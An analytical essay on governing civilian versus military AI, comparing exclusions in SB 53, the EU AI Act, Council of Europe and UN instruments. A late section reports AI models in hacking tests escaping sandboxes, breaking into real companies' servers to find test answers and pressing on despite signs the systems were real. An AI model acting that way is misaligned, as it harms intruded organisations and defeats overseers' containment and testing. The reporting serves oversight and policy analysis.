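# Regulating civilian AI before military AI: the case for it and what it leaves unsolved

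## The choice between regulating civilian AI first and regulating everything together

Most laws and proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cover the systems that companies build and sell, but not those that armed forces build or use. Some researchers think it is right to settle the rules for civilian AI now and negotiate over military AI when states are ready. Critics respond that this leaves the most dangerous users outside the rules, possibly for good. The choice is harder because civilian and military AI are increasingly the same products.

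OpenAI, for example, supplies ChatGPT to both civilian and military organizations. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the Spanish bank BBVA would give the business version to all 120,000 of its employees in 25 countries, with access to the latest models. By mid-2026, OpenAI counted more than 100,000 users at the bank, in departments from legal and risk to customer service. On 31 August 2026, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened a version called ChatGPT Mil to its workforce of more than 3 million. The department promised them "a familiar commercial experience" for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

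Much of this military work resembles civilian office work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists summarising policy documents, drafting procurement papers and compiling compliance checklists. The main difference is that the military product, ChatGPT Mil, runs on government cloud servers, and whatever staff type into it stays there and is not used to train OpenAI's commercial models. GenAI.mil, the platform that hosts it alongside Google's Gemini and the chatbot Grok, had 1.7 million users when ChatGPT Mil arrived, according to Fortune (2026). Three weeks later, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week. Military use also extends beyond unclassified paperwork. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven AI companies to run their models on its classified networks.

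Suppose a legislature passes a safety law for such models with a military exclusion, a clause exempting military, defence or national security uses. The law covers the bank's ChatGPT, but whether it covers the soldiers' version depends on how the clause is worded. If it doesn't, much depends on the contract and the department's own policies. OpenAI describes the soldiers' version as supporting "all lawful uses". Anthropic, which makes the rival model Claude, wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its products out of national security systems. A federal judge called those actions "illegal and baseless" in August 2026, as Vincent reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

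### The terms of the debate

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for starting with companies. It defines civilian AI as all AI except what a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. Military AI, in the broad sense, is any AI that armed forces develop, buy or use, from office software to targeting. The two definitions overlap. ChatGPT Mil, for example, meets both because a company built the model and armed forces use it.

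Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Trager and colleagues require that a model have training data broad enough to make it useful across many tasks, and capabilities that pose serious risks to public safety. A narrow program that picks out tanks in drone footage is therefore not frontier AI, even if it steers a lethal weapon. A good deal of military AI is probably this narrow, so rules for frontier models would not cover it even without a military exclusion.

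A technology is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military purposes. Conn (2025), in *The Role of “Everyone Else” in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI*, points out that armed forces use AI for logistics, personnel, payroll and navigation, often exactly as companies do. Similarly, security firms and criminals can both use a model that searches software for security holes, and nothing technical reliably separates the legitimate use from the misuse.

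In arms control, states agree to limit weapons or their use. One such agreement, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, prohibits or restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its members have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

Parties to agreements of this sort might cheat, so each needs a way to verify that the others keep their word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could be done for AI. Inspectors could check where the computing power is by visiting data centres, counting the specialised chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. To check that nobody is secretly training a very large model, they could have each data centre keep a register of its computing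 jobs and rerun a sample of them on machines both sides trust. Most of the technical methods need years of further research, though physical access can often replace them.

Verification matters more for armies than for companies. A domestic regulator can send inspectors into a firm and punish it for refusing entry, but no state has that power over another state's military. In Graham's report, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Taken literally, that objection to stopping alone leaves room for a mutual limit that each side can check, but nobody yet knows how to verify such a limit well.

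### What each side would give up

Supporters of starting with civilian AI say that companies lead AI development, that states can agree on rules for companies sooner than on rules for one another's armies, and that civilian rules would prepare the way for military ones. Waiting for a military agreement would therefore leave companies unregulated in the meantime.

Critics reply that the most harmful things AI could do are military. Trager and colleagues largely grant this premise, writing that militaries control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities. Conn argues that a discussion that excludes the military leaves out both the deadliest uses of AI and those most likely to violate fundamental rights. Critics also fear that a military exemption, once written into law, will remain.

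### Order and scope

In this debate, people often confuse the question of which kind of AI governments should regulate first with the question of what the rules should eventually cover. Someone can consistently want governments to start with civilian AI and eventually regulate all AI, including military AI.

The strength of the arguments depends on whether military AI is left out permanently or only regulated later. Militaries hold the deadliest capabilities, which is a strong objection to a final regime that leaves them out. It is a weaker objection to a plan that covers them five years later, because it then needs a further premise, either that the harm will come within those five years or that the second step will never follow. Similarly, the claim that arms control is slow is a reason to regulate civilian AI first, but not to exempt militaries permanently.

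Four positions result:

| Position | Where the work starts | What the rules finally cover | Sets of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian-first | Civilian AI | Civilian and military AI | Usually two |
| Civilian-only | Civilian AI | Civilian AI | One |
| Parallel tracks | Both at once | Civilian and military AI | Two |
| Comprehensive regime | Both at once | Civilian and military AI | One |

Parallel tracks and a comprehensive regime would both regulate civilian and military AI at the same time. They differ in whether companies and armies would be subject to the same rules.

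Trager and colleagues take the civilian-first position, saying that civilian AI should be the "first priority". But they add in a footnote to that sentence that regulating military use is also urgent and that states should pursue it in parallel. They also call civilian rules a first step toward eventually regulating state and military uses. This puts them closer to the parallel position than their reputation suggests. They seem to mean that work on both should start now, but that civilian regulation will probably be finished first and should not wait for military regulation. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, the shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, is easier to misread. It mentions military systems only to exclude them, because they need "a distinct regulatory approach", and does not say that regulating them is urgent.

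A regime can become civilian-only without anyone having argued for it, if a law excludes military AI and lawmakers make no commitment to regulate it later. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studies jurisdictions that regulate general-purpose AI but host no frontier developer. Exclusions for defence and national security recur across its sample, most clearly in the European Union's AI Act. Military AI in those places falls under a separate legal regime, so the exclusions do not show that it is unregulated. However, governments often do not publish the rules of that regime, and outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) takes the bleaker view that no binding standards govern how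 armed forces design, validate or deploy these systems.

The United Nations has ended up with parallel tracks for civilian and military AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance, and confined both to "the non-military domain". Eight months earlier, the General Assembly had adopted *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), which affirms that international law, including the law of war, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The military track also includes the talks on autonomous weapons.

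Those talks have gone slowly. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the November 2026 conference ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN's civilian track has not yet produced binding rules either. Its panel writes reports that the resolution calls "non-prescriptive", and the Dialogue is a place for discussion.

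The usual model for a comprehensive regime is an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Trager and colleagues say such a body would cover both civilian and military uses, and call it desirable but likely to need prolonged effort. Conn argues that every discussion of AI governance should include military uses, because armed forces are among the most cautious adopters of new technology outside wartime and their standards could raise those of the consumer market.

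Some rules may have to cover civilian and military AI together. One example is a treaty that bans training models above a certain size. Scher and Thiergart expect a government that wanted to break it to do so covertly, spreading the work over many smaller sites, which is why inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres. If military data centres were exempt, the government could train the model there instead. A duty to label AI-generated images, however, would work about as well if it exempted the military.

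### Different dangers in mind

The two sides often talk past each other because they are worried about different things.

One danger is accident and loss of control, in which an AI system does harm that nobody intended or resists correction. This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each disclosed that AI agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs. A number of leading scientists believe that much more powerful systems could threaten human extinction.

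Another is misuse by private actors. Trager and colleagues mention scams, disinformation, cyber-attacks and the use of AI to help design biological or chemical weapons, whose effects could cross borders.

The remaining danger is the use of AI in war. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings and indiscriminate attacks for which no one can be held accountable. Escalation is another danger, because automated systems can turn a clash into a larger war by responding faster than commanders can think.

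Someone who mainly fears loss of control or misuse could be right to favor regulating civilian AI first, because the organizations that train and sell frontier models are mostly companies. Someone who mainly fears killing in war could also be right that a law that covers BBVA but exempts the Pentagon does very little about that danger.

However, the dangers occur together when a military system uses a frontier model while a rival is catching up. Trager and colleagues think that competition between armed forces can become much fiercer than competition between firms, and that states behind the leaders may have the strongest incentive to cut corners on safety. They recall that Manhattan Project scientists saw a small chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, but the test went ahead. That story is hard to reconcile with Conn's view of militaries as careful customers,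 though she makes an exception for wartime, when armies may field new weapons too quickly and without proper testing.

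## Where the line between civilian and military AI is drawn

Any law that exempts military AI needs a test for what counts as military. Lawmakers can base the test on who builds a system, the purpose it is sold for, or what its users do with it. The same model can be civilian under one test and military under another, so readers who know only that a law "excludes defence" know little about which systems it exempts.

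The tests also differ in how easily an outsider can apply them. The public usually knows which company trained a model, and a sale leaves contracts and product documents that a regulator can ask to see. But often only the users know what they do with a system, and an intelligence service is unlikely to disclose it. A test based on use is therefore the hardest to enforce, although it follows the danger most closely.

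### Who builds the system

Trager and colleagues propose a definition of civilian AI that depends mainly on whether a state built the system. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), adopted in 2025, works in a similar way. It applies to any "person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning.

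Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a summary of the risk assessment for each new model, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, but all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

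None of these duties depends on who the customer is, since to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, whether a bank or the Pentagon. If a company substantially modified a model for the Pentagon alone, it would apparently still have to publish a transparency report listing the model's intended uses. It could redact passages to protect national security, but it would then have to describe what it had removed and why, as far as security allowed, and keep the full version for five years.

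The California law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any "lawful activity of the federal government", so the state does not control what the Pentagon does with a model. A developer must consider whether its model could carry out a destructive cyberattack on its own, unless the attack would be a lawful federal operation. Federal law also overrides state law where the two conflict, and a federal contract might create such a conflict. The state law probably would not apply at all to a model that a federal laboratory trained for itself, since a state can hardly regulate the federal government's own work.

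New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Outside the United States, duties on developers are rare. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found that only the European Union (EU) imposes a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated. Across the sample, prohibitions on how a system is used are nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what it can do. This makes sense for places that host no frontier developer and have little power over companies abroad. But it also means that an exemption for military use removes most of the rules, because few of them bind developers regardless of how their systems are used.

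### What the system is for, and what users do with it

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act combines a test of purpose with a test of use. It exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". EU lawmakers have since amended other paragraphs of the article, but not this exemption.

The word "exclusively" matters most to sellers. If a company offers a system to both an army and civilian customers, the system is dual-use and the company has to comply with the EU AI Act. This reading comes from *Recital 24*, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the Act's articles. The army's own use of the system remains exempt.

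The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind the courts, give the example of a company that offers live face recognition both to the police and for national security, and so must make sure the product complies with the Act. The police may use it in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding missing persons or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act does not apply when an intelligence agency uses the same product in the same places to gather intelligence.

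The exemption holds "regardless of the type of entity" using the AI. A private firm is therefore exempt while it gathers intelligence on a state's behalf. By the same logic, soldiers are not exempt when they help the police control a riot.

A test of purpose needs a definition of the purpose, but the Act's adopted article does not define "military purposes". The civil society group ECNL (2022) had complained that the draft left the term unclear. The draft referred to the EU treaty's provisions on foreign and security policy, which mention decisions and operations with "military or defence implications" but do not define that phrase. It is therefore unclear whether an army's payroll software serves a military purpose, though every defence ministry would presumably argue that it does.

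"National security" is a little clearer. The European Commission follows the EU's Court of Justice, which has described it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for instance against terrorism. Road safety and the administration of justice fall outside it. But the police also work against terrorism to protect "public security", and the Act covers that work. Verfassungsblog warns that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice.

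The Act's military paragraph exempts "AI systems", whereas its paragraph on scientific research exempts "AI systems or AI models". The Act places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which AI systems are built on. Read literally, the military exemption therefore does not free a developer from its duties for a model it sells to an army. A defence ministry could reply that the military paragraph also protects member states' powers over national security. The question matters only for a model made solely for the military, because if a model is also on sale to the public in the EU, its developer owes those duties anyway.

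Police and relief agencies sometimes use AI systems that were built for an army. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act brings such a system under the Act as soon as it is used this way, even temporarily, and makes the new user responsible for compliance. The Commission adds that the user must check compliance before the new use begins.

Civilian users of a military AI system could find it difficult to comply with the EU's AI Act. Suppose a relief agency borrows an army's program for spotting people in aerial photographs and uses it to look for flood survivors. If the Act treats that use as high-risk, someone has to document the program's training data, which the army may have classified. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) think that repurposed military systems would probably count as high-risk. They ask what guarantees that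 the new users will comply, and what happens if they don't.

*Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes people on both sides of this question. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi thinks a check at this stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected their data or what they assumed. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify points out that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards. Both are probably right, but an army certifies that a system works for military purposes, which is little evidence of how often it would pick out the wrong person in a peaceful crowd.

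### Defence and national security in the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024. Its exclusions depend on the activity the AI is used for, and they treat national defence and national security differently.

The convention does not cover national defence at all. The Council's founding Statute excludes defence from its work, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its proposal for an EU decision on the convention. National security activities are also excluded, but on the understanding that states conduct them in line with international human rights law and with respect for democratic institutions.

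Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security exemption a "blanket" one, which applies whatever kind of body carries out the activity. The condition mostly repeats obligations that states already have. Still, critics of an intelligence service can quote it, while critics of an army have no equivalent sentence in the convention.

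Constantino and van der Linden report that the negotiators had narrower wording in a December 2023 draft, which exempted only the protection of "essential" national security interests. That wording might have led to disputes over which interests were essential, but a government claiming the exemption would at least have had to argue that its interests qualified.

### Two UN resolutions that exclude each other's subject

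The United Nations treats military and civilian AI as separate domains but has defined neither. General Assembly resolution 79/239, on military AI, "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". The later resolution 79/325, which created the scientific panel and the yearly Dialogue, leaves out the military domain.

The explicit limit in the civilian resolution was added late. Member states had been negotiating the text since January 2025, and Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that the limit first appeared in the third revision, on 24 June.

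This division works well enough for a targeting system or a tool for screening job applicants, but badly for a general-purpose model that a bank and an army both use. The panel can assess research on the model's use at the bank, and the military process can take up its use in the army. Many of the dangers, though, come from abilities that the model acquires in training, before either customer has it, such as skill at finding security holes, and those abilities are available to every user.

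Resolution 79/239 covers the whole life cycle of AI "applied in the military domain", beginning with "pre-design". That would include training for a model built for military use, but a commercial model becomes military only when an army adopts it, after its training is over. The scientific panel could presumably describe the model's abilities, since they are facts about a commercial product, but it would have to leave out how armies might use them.

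The General Assembly, the parent body of both processes, can still discuss the whole model, and so can the Security Council, which held a meeting on AI in July 2023. But neither resolution sets up a body of experts to do so, and the separate UN talks on autonomous weapons deal only with weapons. The next chance to change this is the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement in which states first decided to create the panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly may then reconsider the terms of reference of both.

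### Why states insist on the exclusions

Schwab and colleagues mention the exclusions they found across their twenty jurisdictions only when explaining why they left defence and national security rules out of the study. They did not count the exclusions, so the survey shows that the pattern is common but not how common.

One reason governments give for exempting military AI is that the body making the rules has no power over defence. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of the member states, and recital 24 of the EU AI Act cites this as a ground for the exemption. The Council of Europe's Statute similarly puts defence outside that organisation's powers.

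Constantino and van der Linden doubt that the EU treaty required the exemption. They cite *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment about governments that had made telecommunications companies store customer data on national security grounds. The Court of Justice held that this purpose did not by itself put the storage requirements outside EU law. The ruling is a good argument against exempting companies whenever they work for a security agency, but a weaker one for regulating an army's own software, which was not at issue in the case.

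Another reason is that other law already applies. Recital 24 describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. National law can also apply. Constantino and van der Linden cite a 2017 Dutch act that requires the intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, much as the AI Act requires of others. They doubt that every member state is so careful, and they note that the law of war, if enforced at all, is usually enforced years after the fact.

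The AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to document their data, testing and known weaknesses. Such documentation for a military system would be very useful to an enemy. The need for secrecy is a good reason to keep it from the public, and perhaps from civilian regulators, but does not show that nobody outside the chain of command should read it.

Sovereignty limits the EU's oversight of even the projects it pays for. The European Defence Fund has put €18 million into FaRADAI, a project to develop AI for military settings where data is scarce. Besliu reports that no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to such systems after the projects end. Gambula told her that constitutional and sovereignty constraints rule out American-style centralised oversight.

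### How separable the technology is

A legal line between civilian and military AI is easier to maintain if the systems themselves differ. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) proposes two ways to judge whether they do for foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. Hickey wrote the paper at OpenAI and is mainly concerned with whether rival states can tell what a model is for, which is much the same problem a regulator faces.

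He first considers specialisation, meaning how far the models that work well for companies differ from those that work well for armies. Drones are fairly separable. A drone needs a model that is good at spatial navigation and small enough to run on board, because it can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre. An office assistant needs general analytical ability and can run in the cloud. Research and engineering are much less separable, since both sectors use the same skills.

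He then asks how much a civilian gain raises military capability. If civilian capability rises by *x* percent and military capability rises by *y* percent as a result, the ratio *y*/*x* measures the spillover. For example, if models become 10 percent better at planning supermarket deliveries and this improves military supply planning by 8 percent, the ratio is 0.8. When the ratio is close to 1, civilian advances raise military capability about as much as civilian capability, and the two sectors are very hard to tell apart. An army gains little from civilian advances when the ratio is close to 0.

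Hickey offers no measurements, and it is unclear what a percentage of "military capability" in general would mean. The ratio is more useful when applied to a single task. It is probably low for steering a missile and high for writing software.

In July 2024 Hickey judged the overall ratio to be low. He wrote that models were not robust or reliable enough for many military settings and that armed forces had barely integrated them. His judgement about integration is now out of date, because the Pentagon has since used commercial models widely. Specialisation also looks low, at least for office work, since ChatGPT Mil differs so little from the commercial product.

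Reliability is harder to assess. Armed forces now use the models widely, so they evidently find them good enough for paperwork and some analysis. That does not show that the models are reliable enough to direct weapons, and the unsanctioned actions that testers disclosed in July 2026 are a reason to doubt that they are. The barrier Hickey described therefore no longer applies to much of what armies do, but it may still apply to directing weapons, the most dangerous use.

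Hickey also finds that civilian and military AI are easier to separate closer to the weapon. Algorithms are almost impossible to sort into civilian and military, software is somewhat easier, and hardware is easiest. The Aegis missile defence system, for example, uses narrow AI that can intercept short- and medium-range missiles and do little else, so an observer can tell what it is for. He therefore thinks limits on weapons platforms are more workable than limits on models. Platform limits would help address worries about autonomous weapons, but they would do little about cyber weapons, which have no platform to inspect.

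### Four hard cases

The table applies the three tests to four systems, using SB 53 for the builder test and the EU AI Act for the tests of purpose and use. In these examples, the army and the agencies are European, and any frontier model comes from a company that SB 53 covers. "Covered" means only that the law applies, and the duties it imposes may be light.

| System | Builder | Purpose of sale | Use |
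|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a classified network | Covered | Exempt if this version is only for the military, covered if the same product has civilian buyers | Exempt |
| Drone vision model reused at a border | Not covered, because it is not a frontier model | Exempt when sold to the army alone | Covered at the border, unless the purpose is national security |
| Logistics planner | The model underneath is covered if it is a frontier model, but not the planner | Covered if it also has civilian buyers | Exempt for supplying troops, covered for disaster relief |
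| Cyber model lent to an intelligence agency | Covered, unless the loan is mainly for evaluation | Exempt if it is only for national security | Exempt |

Whether the AI Act applies to the chatbot can depend on how the company supplies it. If the company sells a defence ministry the same product that it sells to banks, the product is dual-use and has to comply with the Act. If it makes a separate military version and installs it on the ministry's own network, that version is arguably a different system with an exclusively military purpose, even though the two may share all the code that matters. The company would still have duties for the underlying model, since it also sells the model to the public, and would still have duties under SB 53.

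The builder test gives its strangest result with the drone. Under Trager and colleagues' definition, a vision model that a state built for its army is military AI, and it remains so when border guards start to use it on migrants. A test based on use handles this case better. The European Commission says the activities of Frontex, the EU's border agency, fall within the Act. A national government might argue that its own border operation protects national security, particularly if it believes a hostile neighbour is sending the migrants. The Court of Justice lets states define their essential security interests, but they cannot escape EU law merely by invoking those interests.

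A similar dispute could arise over civilian tools that militaries adopt. Besliu reports that an Israeli military intelligence unit has used face recognition from the firm Corsight, together with the consumer service Google Photos, to help identify potential targets. The use test in the EU Act would exempt a European army that used Google Photos in this way, but would cover a European police force that used it to identify suspects.

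The logistics planner can go from exempt to covered by the Act within a week. It is exempt when an army uses it to send ammunition to a brigade, but it falls under the Act when the army uses it to send tents to an earthquake zone, which is a humanitarian purpose. This may not matter much in practice, because the Act places few duties on software that plans deliveries. The builder test does not depend on the cargo, but it does not cover the firm that wrote the planner if that firm built it on someone else's model.

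The cyber model is the most worrying of the four, because the same skill finds a security hole whether the user means to repair or exploit it. In Hickey's terms, the ratio of military to civilian gain must be close to 1. Yet if the developer lends the model only to an intelligence agency, the EU Act exempts both the supply and the use. The loan being free makes no difference, because the Act treats free supply in the course of business the same as a sale. The Council of Europe's convention would also exclude the agency's work, subject to the general condition about human rights.

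Under SB 53, lending a model to a government agency counts as deploying it, unless the agency borrows it mainly to evaluate it. If the agency started with an evaluation and went on to use the model in operations, the loan would at some point become a deployment, and probably nobody outside would notice. The law's exclusion for lawful government activity covers only the US federal government. The developer would therefore have to consider whether a European agency's use of the model could lead to a catastrophic cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but not whether a US federal agency's lawful operation could.

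## The argument that dangerous AI appears first in private companies

The most advanced AI has come from companies, "at least for now", as Trager and colleagues put it. Nuclear weapons and the internet, by contrast, began in state programmes. Trager and colleagues expect serious risks from AI to appear first in companies too, which is one of their main reasons for regulating civilian AI first.

The argument is that dangerous AI will appear first in private companies because they lead in AI. This follows only if the danger comes mainly from the most capable models. If weaker systems can do serious harm when misused, armies could cause the first disasters even if companies lead.

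### Who builds the models and who pays

In 2023, Trager and colleagues pointed out that industry had produced the overwhelming majority of the previous year's leading models, after its share had grown for a decade. Companies still dominate, and the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly statistical survey, attributes more than 90 percent of notable models to industry.

However, this count would miss a secret model. In the edition that Trager and colleagues used, models qualified on criteria such as improvement on the state of the art, historical significance and number of citations. Researchers can't cite a classified model or check how good it is, so the share would look much the same if an intelligence agency had secretly trained something better.

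There is some indirect evidence that no US agency had a better model than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security holes. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, was using Mythos Preview while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. An agency with a better model would have had little reason to use this one, unless it only wanted to study what others could do with it. Axios could not establish what the NSA was using it for.

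The other evidence is financial. The table compares Trager and colleagues' figures for 2022 with later ones from Stanford HAI and with the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027, as reported by the trade publications MeriTalk and DefenseScoop (2026).

| Money | Amount | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in US AI, 2022 | About $47 billion | Probably omits most of what large companies spend from their own revenue |
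| US government investment in AI, 2022 | About $3 billion | An estimate, which probably misses secret programmes |
| Private investment in US AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | Covers AI businesses of all kinds, not only frontier developers |
| US public contracts and grants for AI, 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion in total | Relies on public procurement data |
| Pentagon request for AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion | Includes command systems, and $46 billion of it is for a multi-year project |
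| Pentagon request for autonomy, drones and contested logistics | $53.6 billion | Includes the drones themselves and military supply |

Private investment grew about sixfold in three years, if the two editions of the index count it the same way. One year of private investment is now about fourteen times the public spending recorded over twelve years, so secret public spending would have to be enormous to close the gap.

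The Pentagon's request for $46 billion for what it calls a "sovereign AI arsenal" is the best reason to think that the gap might narrow. That is nearly as much as private investment in US AI in 2022, but only a sixth of the 2025 total. A new budget line would provide $4.2 billion for military-owned AI infrastructure. The line had no funding in the two previous years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

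But these are requests, and much of the money depends on Congress passing a special budget bill. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $350 billion through that bill, including $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", which covers much more than AI. The headings in these documents may overlap, so adding the figures together could count some of the money twice.

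Even if Congress approves the money, much of it will presumably go to companies for chips, data centres and models. A government that buys its AI from companies is not overtaking them, though it could start to if it trained frontier models in its own data centres.

### Companies and the state in China

The premise also assumes that outsiders can tell a company from the state, which is harder in China. Quartz, summarising the Stanford index, puts private AI investment there at $12.4 billion in 2025, less than a twentieth of the US figure. Yet China released 30 notable models that year, against 50 from the United States, and by March 2026 the best Chinese model was only 2.7 percentage points behind the best American one.

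State money is part of the explanation. Government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. Stanford HAI also counts 85 AI supercomputers in China that the state owns or shares with private partners, as many as in North America, Europe and Central Asia together. This count doesn't measure the machines' power, and private owners still hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity.

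A critic could say that firms which depend so heavily on the state are not private in the sense the argument needs. One reply is that a state can fund a firm without commanding it. A subsidised chatbot company still counts as civilian under Trager and colleagues' definition. Close ties to the state might even make civilian rules easier to impose. In March 2025, for example, Chinese regulators finalised rules that require labels on AI-generated content.

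I think this reply rescues the premise as far as China's own regulators are concerned, but it offers other governments much less.

If the Chinese government can ask a company for a military version of its model without announcing the request, foreign governments have little reason to be reassured that a company built the model.

### Models that broke into real systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its new models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety restrictions and put them in a sealed test environment. The models escaped through a previously unknown security flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Gold (2026), in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*, reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and went to law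 enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). The models also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI did not detect any of this until the intrusion was over.

Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Two of the first three organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. In August, Meta disclosed a similar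 case, which also began with a configuration error in an outside firm's test.

Anthropic first thought its models had attacked real systems because they mistook the systems for part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that this explanation was too generous. The models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5, the model that worried the company most, often carried on even when researchers reran the test with clearer signs that it was not in a simulation. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate.

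These incidents fit the premise well. Companies had built the models, and the dangerous behaviour appeared in the companies' own tests. A law that applied only to models already on sale could have missed it.

These cases are weaker evidence that armed forces did not have the same problem earlier. The public knows about them because a victim noticed one and the companies disclosed the rest. A military laboratory might well classify a similar accident. The victims might still detect the intrusion, as Hugging Face did, but could find it very hard to learn who was behind it.

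The behaviour can also appear once a government has the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. As in the companies' tests, the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. An intelligence agency that wanted a model for hacking would presumably remove those safeguards for real operations as well as for tests.

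### Being first to build and first to do harm

The test incidents were serious, but armed forces have already done far more damage with AI. In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, describes the Israeli military's use of two target-finding systems, Lavender and the Gospel, in Gaza. He writes that the systems helped the military go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day.

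Sullivan argues that this could greatly increase civilian deaths even if every target were lawful. Under the law of war, commanders weigh expected civilian harm against military gain for each strike, not for the whole campaign, so more targets mean more occasions when the law permits some civilian deaths. Even a fairly simple system, well short of a frontier model, could have this effect if it produced targets quickly enough.

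Supporters of regulating companies first can reply that Trager and colleagues are talking about frontier AI, whose dangers come from new and general abilities. A company that trains such a model has access to those abilities before any army that buys the model. This is a good reply, but it narrows the premise by leaving out the kind of harm Sullivan describes.

Sullivan also thinks that armed forces will adopt AI sooner than civilian buyers. He is responding to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread gradually, as electricity did, because institutions are cautious and changing how they work is expensive. They make an exception for military AI, and Sullivan tries to explain why it differs.

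A hospital that adopts an unreliable system may harm its patients and be sued for it, so doctors tend to wait. An army has more reason to hurry, because even a small advantage can matter in war and its rivals may adopt the system first. If the system fails, the losses fall on taxpayers or on civilians near the fighting. Secrecy makes the failure harder for outsiders to discover.

The Pentagon's own AI strategy supports him. It tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and it orders a funding review for exercises that use AI too little. In Ukraine, the government-backed programme Brave1 invites foreign arms companies to test their products at the front without waiting months for permits.

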